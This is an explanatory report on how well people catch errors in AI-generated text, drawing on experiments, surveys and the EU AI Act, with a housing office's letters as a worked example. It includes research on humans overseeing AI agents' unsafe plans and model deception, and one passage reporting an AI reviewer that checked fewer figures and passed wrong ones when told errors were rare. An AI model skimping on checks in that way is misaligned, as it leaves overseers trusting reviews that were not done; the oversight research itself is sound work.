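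Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on generated code, and recorded what people did before they missed an error. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six tasks, building small features with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the defect was silent: the code broke a requirement but passed the supplied tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

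Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, so 61% stayed in the finished code. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Almost everyone did some checking of their own:

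| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between checking at all and checking something relevant. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In the housing office, rereading the letter is the generic check, and comparing its requests with the list of outstanding documents is the relevant one.

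Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defects. After 79% of the tasks in which they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, so they could partly tell when they had been careless. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed.

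Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This fits the idea that hurried checking misses more, but repairing a defect also takes time, so participants wouldn't necessarily have found the other defects with five more minutes. Skill also seems to have mattered, as beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

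The experiment also gives a hint about how well people catch rare errors. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between them, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to relax them, but only six people saw the tasks in that order, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The miss rate for silent defects ranged from 25% on the easiest task to 92% on the hardest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. That average comes from code, which people can test by running it, unlike a letter. Some participants also felt that little was at stake. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks began with defective code, and 22% of the patient messages were flawed. Where fewer than 3% of letters are defective, reviewers have less reason to be suspicious and could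 well miss a larger share of the defects.

### Do people trust it more because a machine produced it?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite available signs that it is wrong. In signal detection terms, people set a higher threshold for rejecting something because it came from a machine. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, distinguish this from complacency, in which people under heavy load monitor a trusted machine less closely. Complacency would lower sensitivity, because people collect less evidence. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that reviewing automated suggestions can trigger cognitive biases, and add that researchers know surprisingly little about when this kind of review works.

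People might miss the same errors in a colleague's work, so a high miss rate does not prove automation bias. To test for that bias, researchers have to show people the same error and vary whether they attribute it to a person or a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of its five answers were right. The grade was always wrong. It was too harsh for exercises with four right answers, which deserved 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an algorithm had given the grade, then asked for the teacher's own grade.

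A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. Teachers shown the harsh grade ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair one when they thought the harsh grade came from a colleague, and 1.6 points when they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the label changed the average distance by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance under the human label. With the lenient grade, the averages were 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the algorithm label, a difference that chance could explain.

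The interval for the lenient grade ran from −0.63 to 0.41, so the experiment does not rule out a similar effect there. However, a combined analysis found that the effect differed between harsh and lenient grades. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were younger or more confident with technology, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some intervals overlap. On average, the teachers in the experiment were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work.

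The AI label accounted for only a small part of the error that remained. The existing grade influenced teachers far more than its supposed source did. Teachers who saw a harsh grade attributed to a colleague removed only about half of its three-point error, even with a list showing which answers were right.

The experiment is only an analogy for checking generated text, because the teachers corrected a single number that the researchers had chosen. The list also made the right answer easy to work out, so the experiment measures willingness to overrule a grade more than the ability to find an error. Similarly, a reviewer of housing letters might be quicker to pass a letter that wrongly refuses a tenant something than one that wrongly grants it, but the office would have to test that.

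### When the AI is the checker's assistant

Reviewers may also use AI to help with the checking. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested this with 288 researchers in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 teams to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as they wished, or to leave nearly all the work to ChatGPT. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further tests of its findings.

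An earlier version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), gives the averages:

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

A major error was one that could in theory affect the study's claims. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.017). The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Because assignment was random, this is better evidence than a comparison between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't.

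It is less clear why AI help led to fewer discoveries. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that teams may have followed ChatGPT's suggestions and looked no further. AI-assisted teams that sent fewer prompts found more errors, which fits this explanation, but teams may also have sent more prompts because they were struggling. The difference in major errors appeared only among teams that worked in Stata, one of the two statistics programs in the study.

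This too is an analogy, because the teams checked code that people had written. The AI-led results are also out of date, since the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and current models would probably find far more errors. Even with a better assistant, though, people might still check less carefully than they would without one.

### AI help and the errors that people would have caught

The study by Shi and colleagues is larger and uses newer models. It covers 3,957 items from eight datasets, and 416 people recruited online gave 35,613 judgements. For some items, they judged a model's behaviour, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Others were ordinary questions of fact or reasoning, so the study is partly direct evidence about checking generated text and partly evidence by analogy.

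Three people answered each item without help, and three answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common of the three answers counted as the committee's answer. The assistance worked as follows:

- In Top-N assistance, a Claude Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. They appeared in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence, so that people would not simply take its first choice.
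- In iterative subtask delegation, a Gemini model split the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest to them.

Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet alone on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of all items, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. These are the errors a human reviewer could correct.

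Assistance hardly changed overall accuracy. But the picture is very different when the items are divided by whether the model's own answer was right:

| Committee | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
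| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

With Sonnet's suggestions, the number of items on which people could have corrected the model fell from about 500 to about 280. This loss would be easy to overlook in a batch with few errors. If the Sonnet figures applied to work in which the model was wrong only 2.84% of the time, committees' overall accuracy would rise from about 75% to 82%, even though they would catch 44% fewer of the model's errors.

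Shi and colleagues state that these comparisons are observational. They collected the three conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A general difference in skill would not explain the results, because a less skilled group should have done worse on both kinds of item. Assisted people did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as they would if they had copied it. But the groups could also have differed in how much outside help they used, which nobody knows, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

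Other limitations also make the exact figures less reliable. Each kind of assistance used a different model, so differences between the methods could be due to the models. The answers used to sort the items sometimes differed from the advice people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people.

The detailed results suggest how the assistance went wrong. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of people who chose a suggestion picked the right one on a test of deception, and 16% on a test of which reply a user had preferred. Hiding the ranking didn't solve the problem. The subtasks left people little to do. On a set of questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

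On one set of agents' plans, people also seemed more willing to approve plans when they had help. Unaided committees correctly identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help. A reviewer who became more lenient with housing letters would likewise send back fewer good letters and miss more defects.

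Both methods of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when groups of people should be treated differently, but suggested answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. An office therefore cannot assume that an aid that worked on one task will work on another.

Shi and colleagues also tried using software to choose between the person's answer and the model's on each item. Perfect choices between unaided committees and Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better of the two sources for every item. The software could not reliably identify when the person was right and the model wrong.

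### Human grades as a standard

People who test a model judge usually treat human grades as correct, so a good judge can score badly and a judge that copied all the reviewer's mistakes would get a perfect score. Suppose a reviewer of the housing batch misses 40% of the defective letters and falsely rejects 5% of the good ones. That reviewer would reject 656 letters, of which only 170 are defective. A perfect judge would flag exactly the 284 defective letters and agree with just 170 of the reviewer's 656 rejections, so the office would conclude that the judge missed 74% of the defects.

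A majority vote among people, like one among model judges, helps most when their errors are independent. If each person is right 70% of the time and errs independently, a panel of three will reach the right verdict 78% of the time and a panel of seven 87% of the time. Comparing panels of different sizes can therefore be misleading. For one set of factual questions, Shi and colleagues had extra unaided ratings from an earlier collection, so unaided panels had about seven people and assisted panels about three. This difference reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the extra ratings.

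They also found that their software had distorted the results on the questions about culture. It discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of trivial differences in format, such as "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE", but only 0.08% of the answers given with subtasks, where the screen controlled the format. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions.

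Agreement among people is also weak evidence that they are right. If a committee answered one question correctly and another wrongly, choosing the answer with more agreement would identify the correct one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Text written by people can also be an unreliable standard. The audit of discharge notes found six omissions in the model's drafts. Six doctors had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the model's draft. The auditors took this as a sign that the items mattered little. It could also mean that the doctors shared a blind spot, and comparing the drafts with handwritten notes cannot show which explanation is right.

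Before the office uses reviewers' grades to validate a judge, a person should therefore recheck the disagreements against the case record. This would show that the perfect judge's apparent mistakes were the reviewers' errors. A few letters on which the judge and reviewer agree need the same check, because both may have missed a defect.

### What a clean sample shows when reviewers miss defects

The 3% limit from a clean sample of 100 letters rises when the reviewer misses defects. Let m be the miss rate and p the true defect rate. The reviewer finds a defect in a share p × (1 − m) of letters, so the highest defect rate that remains possible satisfies:

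(1 − p × (1 − m))¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 2.95% / (1 − m)

If the reviewer misses 40% of defects, the limit is 2.95% / 0.6, or about 4.9%. A clean sample could then come from a batch with nearly 500 defective letters in 10,000. The table applies the same formula to other miss rates, including those from the studies of generated code and patient messages:

| Miss rate | Upper limit after a clean sample of 100 | Clean letters needed for a limit of 3% |
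|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 99 |
| 25% | 3.9% | 132 |
| 40% | 4.9% | 165 |
| 61% (silent defects in code) | 7.5% | 252 |
| 66.6% (patient messages) | 8.8% | 298 |

When reviewers miss errors, a poor batch is also much more likely to look clean. For the housing batch, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 100 rises from about one in 18 with a perfect reviewer to more than one in six with a reviewer who misses 40% of them.

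The same correction applies when the reviewer finds defects. Nine defects in 300 letters is an observed rate of 3%, but if the reviewer misses 40% of defects, the best estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%. This assumes that somebody has rechecked the rejected letters and removed any good ones from the count. Otherwise, false rejections will make the count too high, and the office needs the formula that corrects a model judge for both missed defects and false rejections.

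The office can estimate its reviewers' miss rate by mixing letters with known defects into the sample, though a small test won't give a very precise estimate. If reviewers miss eight of 20 planted defects, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 19% to 64%, which would put the upper limit on the defect rate after a clean sample of 100 between 3.6% and 8.2%. The planted defects also need to resemble the real ones, since people find some kinds far more easily than others.

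Suppose, as in the repair example, that 84 of the 90 defective letters in the weak language fail to ask for a document, and that the reviewer reads letters without the case records. The reviewer catches 75% of all other defects but none of these omissions. If the office plants only wrong deadlines, it will measure a miss rate of 25%, although the true miss rate for the batch is 47%. In the weak language, the reviewer would find defects in only about 1.5% of letters, although 30% are defective. The reviewer would find no defects in about three out of four samples of 20 letters in that language, although a sample of that size contains six defective letters on average.

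## What helps reviewers, and what does their checking cost?

The housing office can try to lower its reviewers' miss rate by changing what they see. Tools and proposals often include five aids: links from each claim to its source, highlighting of doubtful passages, a rule that reviewers judge the text before they see a machine's verdict, planted errors, and a second reader. Highlighting has the best evidence, because translators corrected more planted errors when they had it. Studies of source links have measured trust and ratings but not how many errors reviewers catch. The other three aids are mostly proposals.

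### Links from a claim to its source

A reviewer who doubts a sentence has to search for the passage that would confirm it, unless the sentence links to that passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) describes a tool that uses a model to split an answer and the research papers behind it into single claims, then matches them. The reader can click a claim to see its match. A separate list shows relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer.

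In a study of PaperTrail, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two 300-word drafts that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links to source passages for the other. With PaperTrail, they trusted the model less on average (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale) but changed the drafts about as much. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. Nobody counted the errors left in the drafts, so the study can't show whether people who trusted the model less also checked it better.

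*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that participants in its eight-person study often resorted to keyword search when they had no source passage or a poor one. A keyword search can find the right words in the wrong context, such as a symptom that only the doctor mentioned. Participants preferred short passages chosen to explain the answer over passages retrieved by an ordinary search, and one wanted the relevant sentences highlighted within long passages.

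A link also doesn't tell the reviewer which sentences need checking. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) makes this point about the citations in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM, where the user still has to decide whether the cited passage supports the statement. Links don't reveal omissions either, because a missing sentence has no link. For the housing letters, it would be more useful to start from the case record and show, for each outstanding document, the sentence that asks for it, or a blank if there is none.

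### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting directs reviewers' attention to words that a program flags as likely errors. In *QE4PE* (2025), 42 professional translators corrected machine translations of biomedical texts and social media posts, some with highlights and some without. The researchers had inserted critical errors, and the translators edited 16–20% more of them when they had highlights. Most of the highlighting methods marked at least 62% of these errors, so a translator who looked only at marked words could have missed more than a third. The benefit varied with the type of text, the language and the translator's speed.

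*HoT* (2025) had 63 students judge whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, using a pool in which half the answers were wrong. Some answers had highlights linking facts in the model's reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds, but also made the students more likely to accept the answer. The housing office should therefore be wary of marking sentences as "found in the record", because a letter can leave something out even when its sentences match the record.

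*CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags important sentences missing from medical summaries, which is closer to what the office needs. Three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without it. Coverage of the omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the tool, but this counts every omission that either the clinician or the tool marked, including those where the clinician ignored the tool's flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. All three were co-authors of the study. The evidence is weak but promising for a kind of error that people rarely notice unaided.

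The office would also need to know whether the software's marks make reviewers miss more defects in unmarked passages. People may read those passages less carefully, much as the committees in the study by Shi and colleagues corrected fewer of a model's errors when they had its suggestions. To test this, the office could plant 40 defects, half of them in passages the software marks, and compare how many of each half reviewers catch with and without the marks.

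### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

If the reviewer forms an opinion first, the AI's evaluation can't influence it. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals. The reviewer must complete an independent evaluation before the tool shows the AI's results. It then displays the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it gives the AI's reasons, excerpts from the document and the relevant guideline, so that the reviewer can check the evidence for a disputed point.

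Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one simulated review of a research paper and did not measure whether it helped reviewers. The idea has indirect support from the experiment with Greek teachers, who corrected only about half of the error in a harsh grade they had already seen. But under this rule the reviewer still has to do a first evaluation, and the AI can only add a second opinion.

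The rule needs adapting for housing letters because the text to be checked is the machine's output. A reviewer could first read the case record and note the decision, deadline and outstanding documents, then open the letter. If this took two extra minutes per letter, it would add 333 hours to a check of the whole batch, but less than seven hours to a spot-check of 200 letters.

### Planted errors

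Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is paying attention. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 30 people judged each of 120 short summaries, and every judge also saw one example with a very prominent hallucination. The researchers removed the judgements of everyone who missed it, about a third of the total, which left 19 to 22 per summary.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a more informative test. The organisation gives reviewers known-bad outputs during normal work and compares their catch rate with the rate people achieve when they have enough time and resources. If the housing reviewers catch 80% of planted defects on a quiet afternoon and 50% in the last week of the month, the difference probably comes from the workload.

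Planting could also make reviewers more willing to reject letters by making defects more common. If one letter in 20 is planted, the share of defective letters rises from 2.84% to 7.7%. In the signal detection model, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad would then miss 64% of defective letters instead of 82%, while false rejections would rise from about 0.3% to 1.2%. These figures are calculated for an ideal reviewer, and none of these studies tested whether planting has that effect on people. The office would also need a reliable way to avoid sending the planted letters.

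### A second reader

If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects, and their misses are independent, only 16% of defects get past both. In practice, they will tend to miss the same defects, especially omissions if neither has the case record. Adding a second reviewer can also increase false rejections. If either reviewer can reject a letter, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, together they reject nearly 10%.

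Because reading time is limited, a second reading makes sense only for some letters. In 30 hours, one reader can check 600 housing letters and would catch about ten of the 17 defects in them on average. If two readers split those hours and both read the same 300 letters, they would catch about seven of the nine or so defects in them. The office would therefore find more defects by having them read different letters. A second reading is better for the 200 letters that threaten eviction, where the aim is to let no error through.

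A model could do some of the reviewing. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes replacing four human reviews of a scientific paper with two full human reviews, which a model checks, and one critique by a model, which two people check. If checking the critique takes each person a third as long as a full review, human reviewing time falls by a third. This too is a proposal, and the calculation doesn't include how many errors are found.

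### How reviewers experience the work

An aid is of little use if people stop paying attention. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked a model's grading of student answers. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using the model's known weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or concentrating on borderline cases.

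The participants wanted to know exactly what their responsibilities were, to understand how the AI reached its grades, to make a meaningful contribution, and to talk to other reviewers. The researchers used these wishes and theories of job design to develop twelve design considerations. The workshops show that people asked for these things after a short, hurried exercise, but not whether having them would have helped them catch errors.

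The later three-month study of statistics tutors put some of these ideas into practice. In the first weeks, the tutors found reading the learning assistant's conversations "boring", "tedious" and of doubtful value. In week nine, Faas and colleagues changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, for example by length, save them for later, share them with other tutors and message students. Tutors also began to receive comments on their feedback. At the same time, the researchers used the tutors' earlier feedback to change the assistant's instructions, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

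Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because it let them choose the conversations they found most interesting. Most also liked sharing conversations, which some already did through private channels, and one said that sharing created "a sense of community". In the questionnaires, however, all but one tutor rated the task as sociable as before or less so, perhaps because sharing made them notice how little contact the work usually involved.

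The tutors doubted their impact to the end. At least one had noticed the change in the assistant, but they could not see what happened to later comments. They were also still unsure what they should want from the assistant. One realised that something they had treated as a problem in one conversation had looked like "the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for a missing connection between a reviewer's comments and what the system does next.

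The study is valuable because the tutors did the work as part of their real jobs, but it measured their experience, not the errors they found. The popular filter could make a spot-check worse. If housing reviewers choose the letters that interest them, their defect rate will cover only those letters, so the office still needs to assign some at random. The office could do more to address the tutors' main complaint by telling reviewers each month which of their rejections led to a changed prompt and how many letters the change affected.

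### When checking turns into signing

A required approval becomes a formality if the reviewer can't read what they are signing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that this will happen whenever the amount of AI output persistently exceeds the capacity to review it. If two housing reviewers with 60 hours between them must approve all 10,000 letters, they have less than 22 seconds per letter. At three minutes each, they could read about 1,200. It would be more honest to check a proper sample and sign for the whole batch on that basis than to initial every letter.

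Reviewers also need the authority to reject text. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association), Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, refers to a problem David Woods described in 1985, in which automation has the practical authority while a person keeps the responsibility. A reviewer may have a "reject" button but lack authority in practice, for example if every rejected letter counts against a posting target or the reviewer has to rewrite it in their own time.

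Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that the studies often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what power to overrule. Most argued for their safeguards without measuring them.

The office can check its own records for signs that reviewers are approving letters without checking them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. At the batch's defect rate, a housing reviewer who catches 60% of defects and never rejects a good letter would approve 200 letters in a row only about 3% of the time, so a run of 200 approvals is a good reason to look at how the reviewer is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking approvals per hour and setting a maximum workload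 for each reviewer. A high rejection rate is weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may be rejecting good letters.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, warn that a label saying text has been checked can go on reassuring people after the checking has become superficial. On an economics course at a London university, a tutor whom the students knew checked AI-generated study materials, which carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified". Dang and Nguyen quote a student who didn't trust AI but did trust the tutor. They recommend keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when.

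### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has put the abilities of a human overseer into law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, under which the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- remain alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
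- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to competent, trained people with sufficient authority. A person who isn't allowed to refuse to sign would lack that authority. The summary includes no minimum reading time or maximum number of cases, although someone with 22 seconds per letter can hardly interpret the output correctly.

Staying alert to automation bias may be the hardest of these abilities to provide. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Training could warn the clinicians of this risk, but the organisation would still have to test whether they made fewer such errors afterwards.

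These duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which the European Commission says include examining visa applications and preparing court rulings. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, explaining that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were late. The Commission gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

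Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. If the housing office were in the EU, a tool that only put an officer's decision into a letter would be less likely to count as high-risk than one that helped decide who qualified for support. Adding a reviewer would not change the classification, because the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, treat human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, not a way to avoid it.

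### Writing by hand against generating, checking and repairing

A model can write a letter in seconds, but the office should compare the whole of each way of working:

time with the model = time to generate + time to check + (share sent back × time to repair)

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, also counts the time lost to defects that get through, because skipping the check would otherwise appear to save time. He imagines two analysts using a model to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One spends 34 minutes, including finding and fixing two wrong figures. The other likes the draft, skips the check and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes than the first, but someone else will lose time when the wrong figures come to light.

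Including review time can greatly change published claims about how much faster models make work. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper put the speedup for GPT-5, now an old model, at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

Lijo compares time saved with errors by calculating a break-even point. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per 100 tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes for every three extra defects. The tool is worth using if each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

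Suppose a housing officer needs 12 minutes to write a letter, three to check one generated by a language model and ten to repair one that a reviewer has sent back. Generating a letter takes almost no staff time. The reviewer misses 40% of defects and rejects 5% of good letters, so 6.6% go back. Checking and repair then take an average of 3.7 minutes per letter, which is 8.3 minutes less than writing it by hand. About 1.1% of the letters go out with a defect. Even if letters written by hand had no defects, using the model would save staff time overall unless each missed defect took more than about 12 hours to put right.

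The same figures show where checking every letter is worth the time:

| Letters | Defect rate | Checking and repair per letter | Defects stopped per 100 letters | Staff time per defect stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 2.84% | 3.7 minutes | 1.7 | 3.6 hours |
| Weak language | 30% | 5.2 minutes | 18 | 29 minutes |
| All other languages | 2% | 3.6 minutes | 1.2 | 5 hours |

If a wrong letter wastes two hours for the office and the tenant, the office should check every letter in the weak language but only a sample of the rest. If a wrong letter could make someone lose their home, the office should read every letter of that kind.

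Lijo also uses a simple model of search to predict how much checking is worthwhile. If a defect takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through, it makes sense to check every output until the defect rate falls below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, someone would first have to check about 350 drafts and find no defects. The model also predicts that workers will check less as the AI improves, so they will work faster but let through about as many defects as before. Lijo tested some of the predictions on AI reviewers but not on people. When an AI reviewer was told that drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none.

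### Norwegian newsrooms and the burden of verification

For *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026), Christoph Trattner of the University of Bergen asked three news organisations what checking costs them. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before journalists see them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six first attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. Trattner doesn't report how many of these rejections were right or how many bad suggestions passed, so the rejection rate doesn't show how well the second model checks.

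At the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, reporters write the stories and a model summarizes them. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter takes between a few seconds and two minutes to check a summary, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing a summary by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes. Vold guesses that about one summary in ten needs fixing, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses the main point.

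By these estimates, the reporter saves between one and nearly five minutes per summary. With 15 to 20 stories a day, the whole newsroom saves about 15 to 100 minutes, not counting time spent on repairs. But if an editor would not otherwise have read the summary, the two checks could take four minutes in total, longer than writing a quick summary by hand.

Nobody timed any of this. Trattner discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, which also owns VG, help fund his research centre, and that he is preparing a grant application with the third newspaper.

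Feigh is more pessimistic about the time and effort checking takes. A writer usually knows when a text is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there are errors to find, or what and where they might be, so it is hard to know when to stop. Checkers who find an error have to correct it and check again, and when they find nothing, the effort can feel wasted, which makes it harder to stay attentive. She cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster.

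That trial used tools from early 2025. Lijo reanalysed its 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how he averaged the times. He also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Feigh herself says such studies don't establish how much effort verification takes in every case.

Trattner cites two surveys in which office workers reported a lot of rework. In one by the software company Workday, 3,200 employees reported spending nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them on correcting its output, which leaves a net saving of about 60%. In the other, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, 1,150 US employees said that dealing with a piece of poor AI-generated work took nearly two hours. That figure covers only work that people had already found to be poor, so it isn't the average time spent checking. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates.

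Comparing review time with generation time can also mislead. One of the five software practitioners Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* said that reviewing AI-written code took three to four times as long as generating it. The review could still be much quicker than writing the code by hand. That practitioner also spent two-thirds of the time refining the specification before the model wrote anything, and the comparison should include that time.

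### Is checking cheap for people who know the source?

According to Trattner, the difference arises because the reporter at Bergens Tidende already knows what the summary should contain, while an office worker often has to find out what a right answer would look like. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific papers: the author works out the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

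Dang and Nguyen report that their tutor, who taught the course, needed about 30 minutes to produce and check each week's ten-minute podcast, questions and answers, and study guide. That time included changing prompts and regenerating weak sections. This is quick, since listening to the podcast alone takes ten minutes, but it is one tutor's own estimate. In *Real-World Summarization*, experts rechecked some of the passages that crowd workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half of them. The workers didn't know the source texts, and the researchers suspect that they marked statements as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in a long source.

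Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded people who knew the Mars papers well from their experiment because they expected them to have an unfair advantage. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether knowing the papers helps reviewers.

The newsroom comparison can't establish the explanation either, because too much else differs. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) lists four things that affect checking time: how new the content is, what evidence is available, how expert the checker is, and what depends on the result. On nearly all of these, a summary of a news story is easier to check than a long business report. Trattner acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the reporter's knowledge from the effect of a narrow task, which may produce fewer errors.

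Knowing the source could also make some errors harder to notice. A reporter who remembers the story may understand an unclear summary and not realise that a reader would miss the point. The newspaper could test this by planting errors in 40 summaries and giving each one to the reporter who wrote the story and to a colleague who hadn't read it. If Trattner is right, the reporters will be faster and catch at least as many errors, but their speed is no advantage if they catch fewer.

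By this explanation, the housing office would do better to have each officer check the letters about their own cases. If this took one minute per letter instead of three, the whole batch would take 167 hours instead of 500. But officers know the cases only because they have already spent time on them. If the office later uses a model to read the records and propose the decisions as well, nobody will know the cases in advance, so nobody will be able to check the letters as quickly.

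## Can people check work that they could not do themselves?

Housing reviewers can check a deadline because they can look it up. They have more trouble with a letter that explains how a change in benefit rules affects a tenant's rent, if nobody in the office knows the rules. A simple argument suggests that people cannot really check text like this:

- To judge whether a text is right, a reviewer has to know what a right one would contain.
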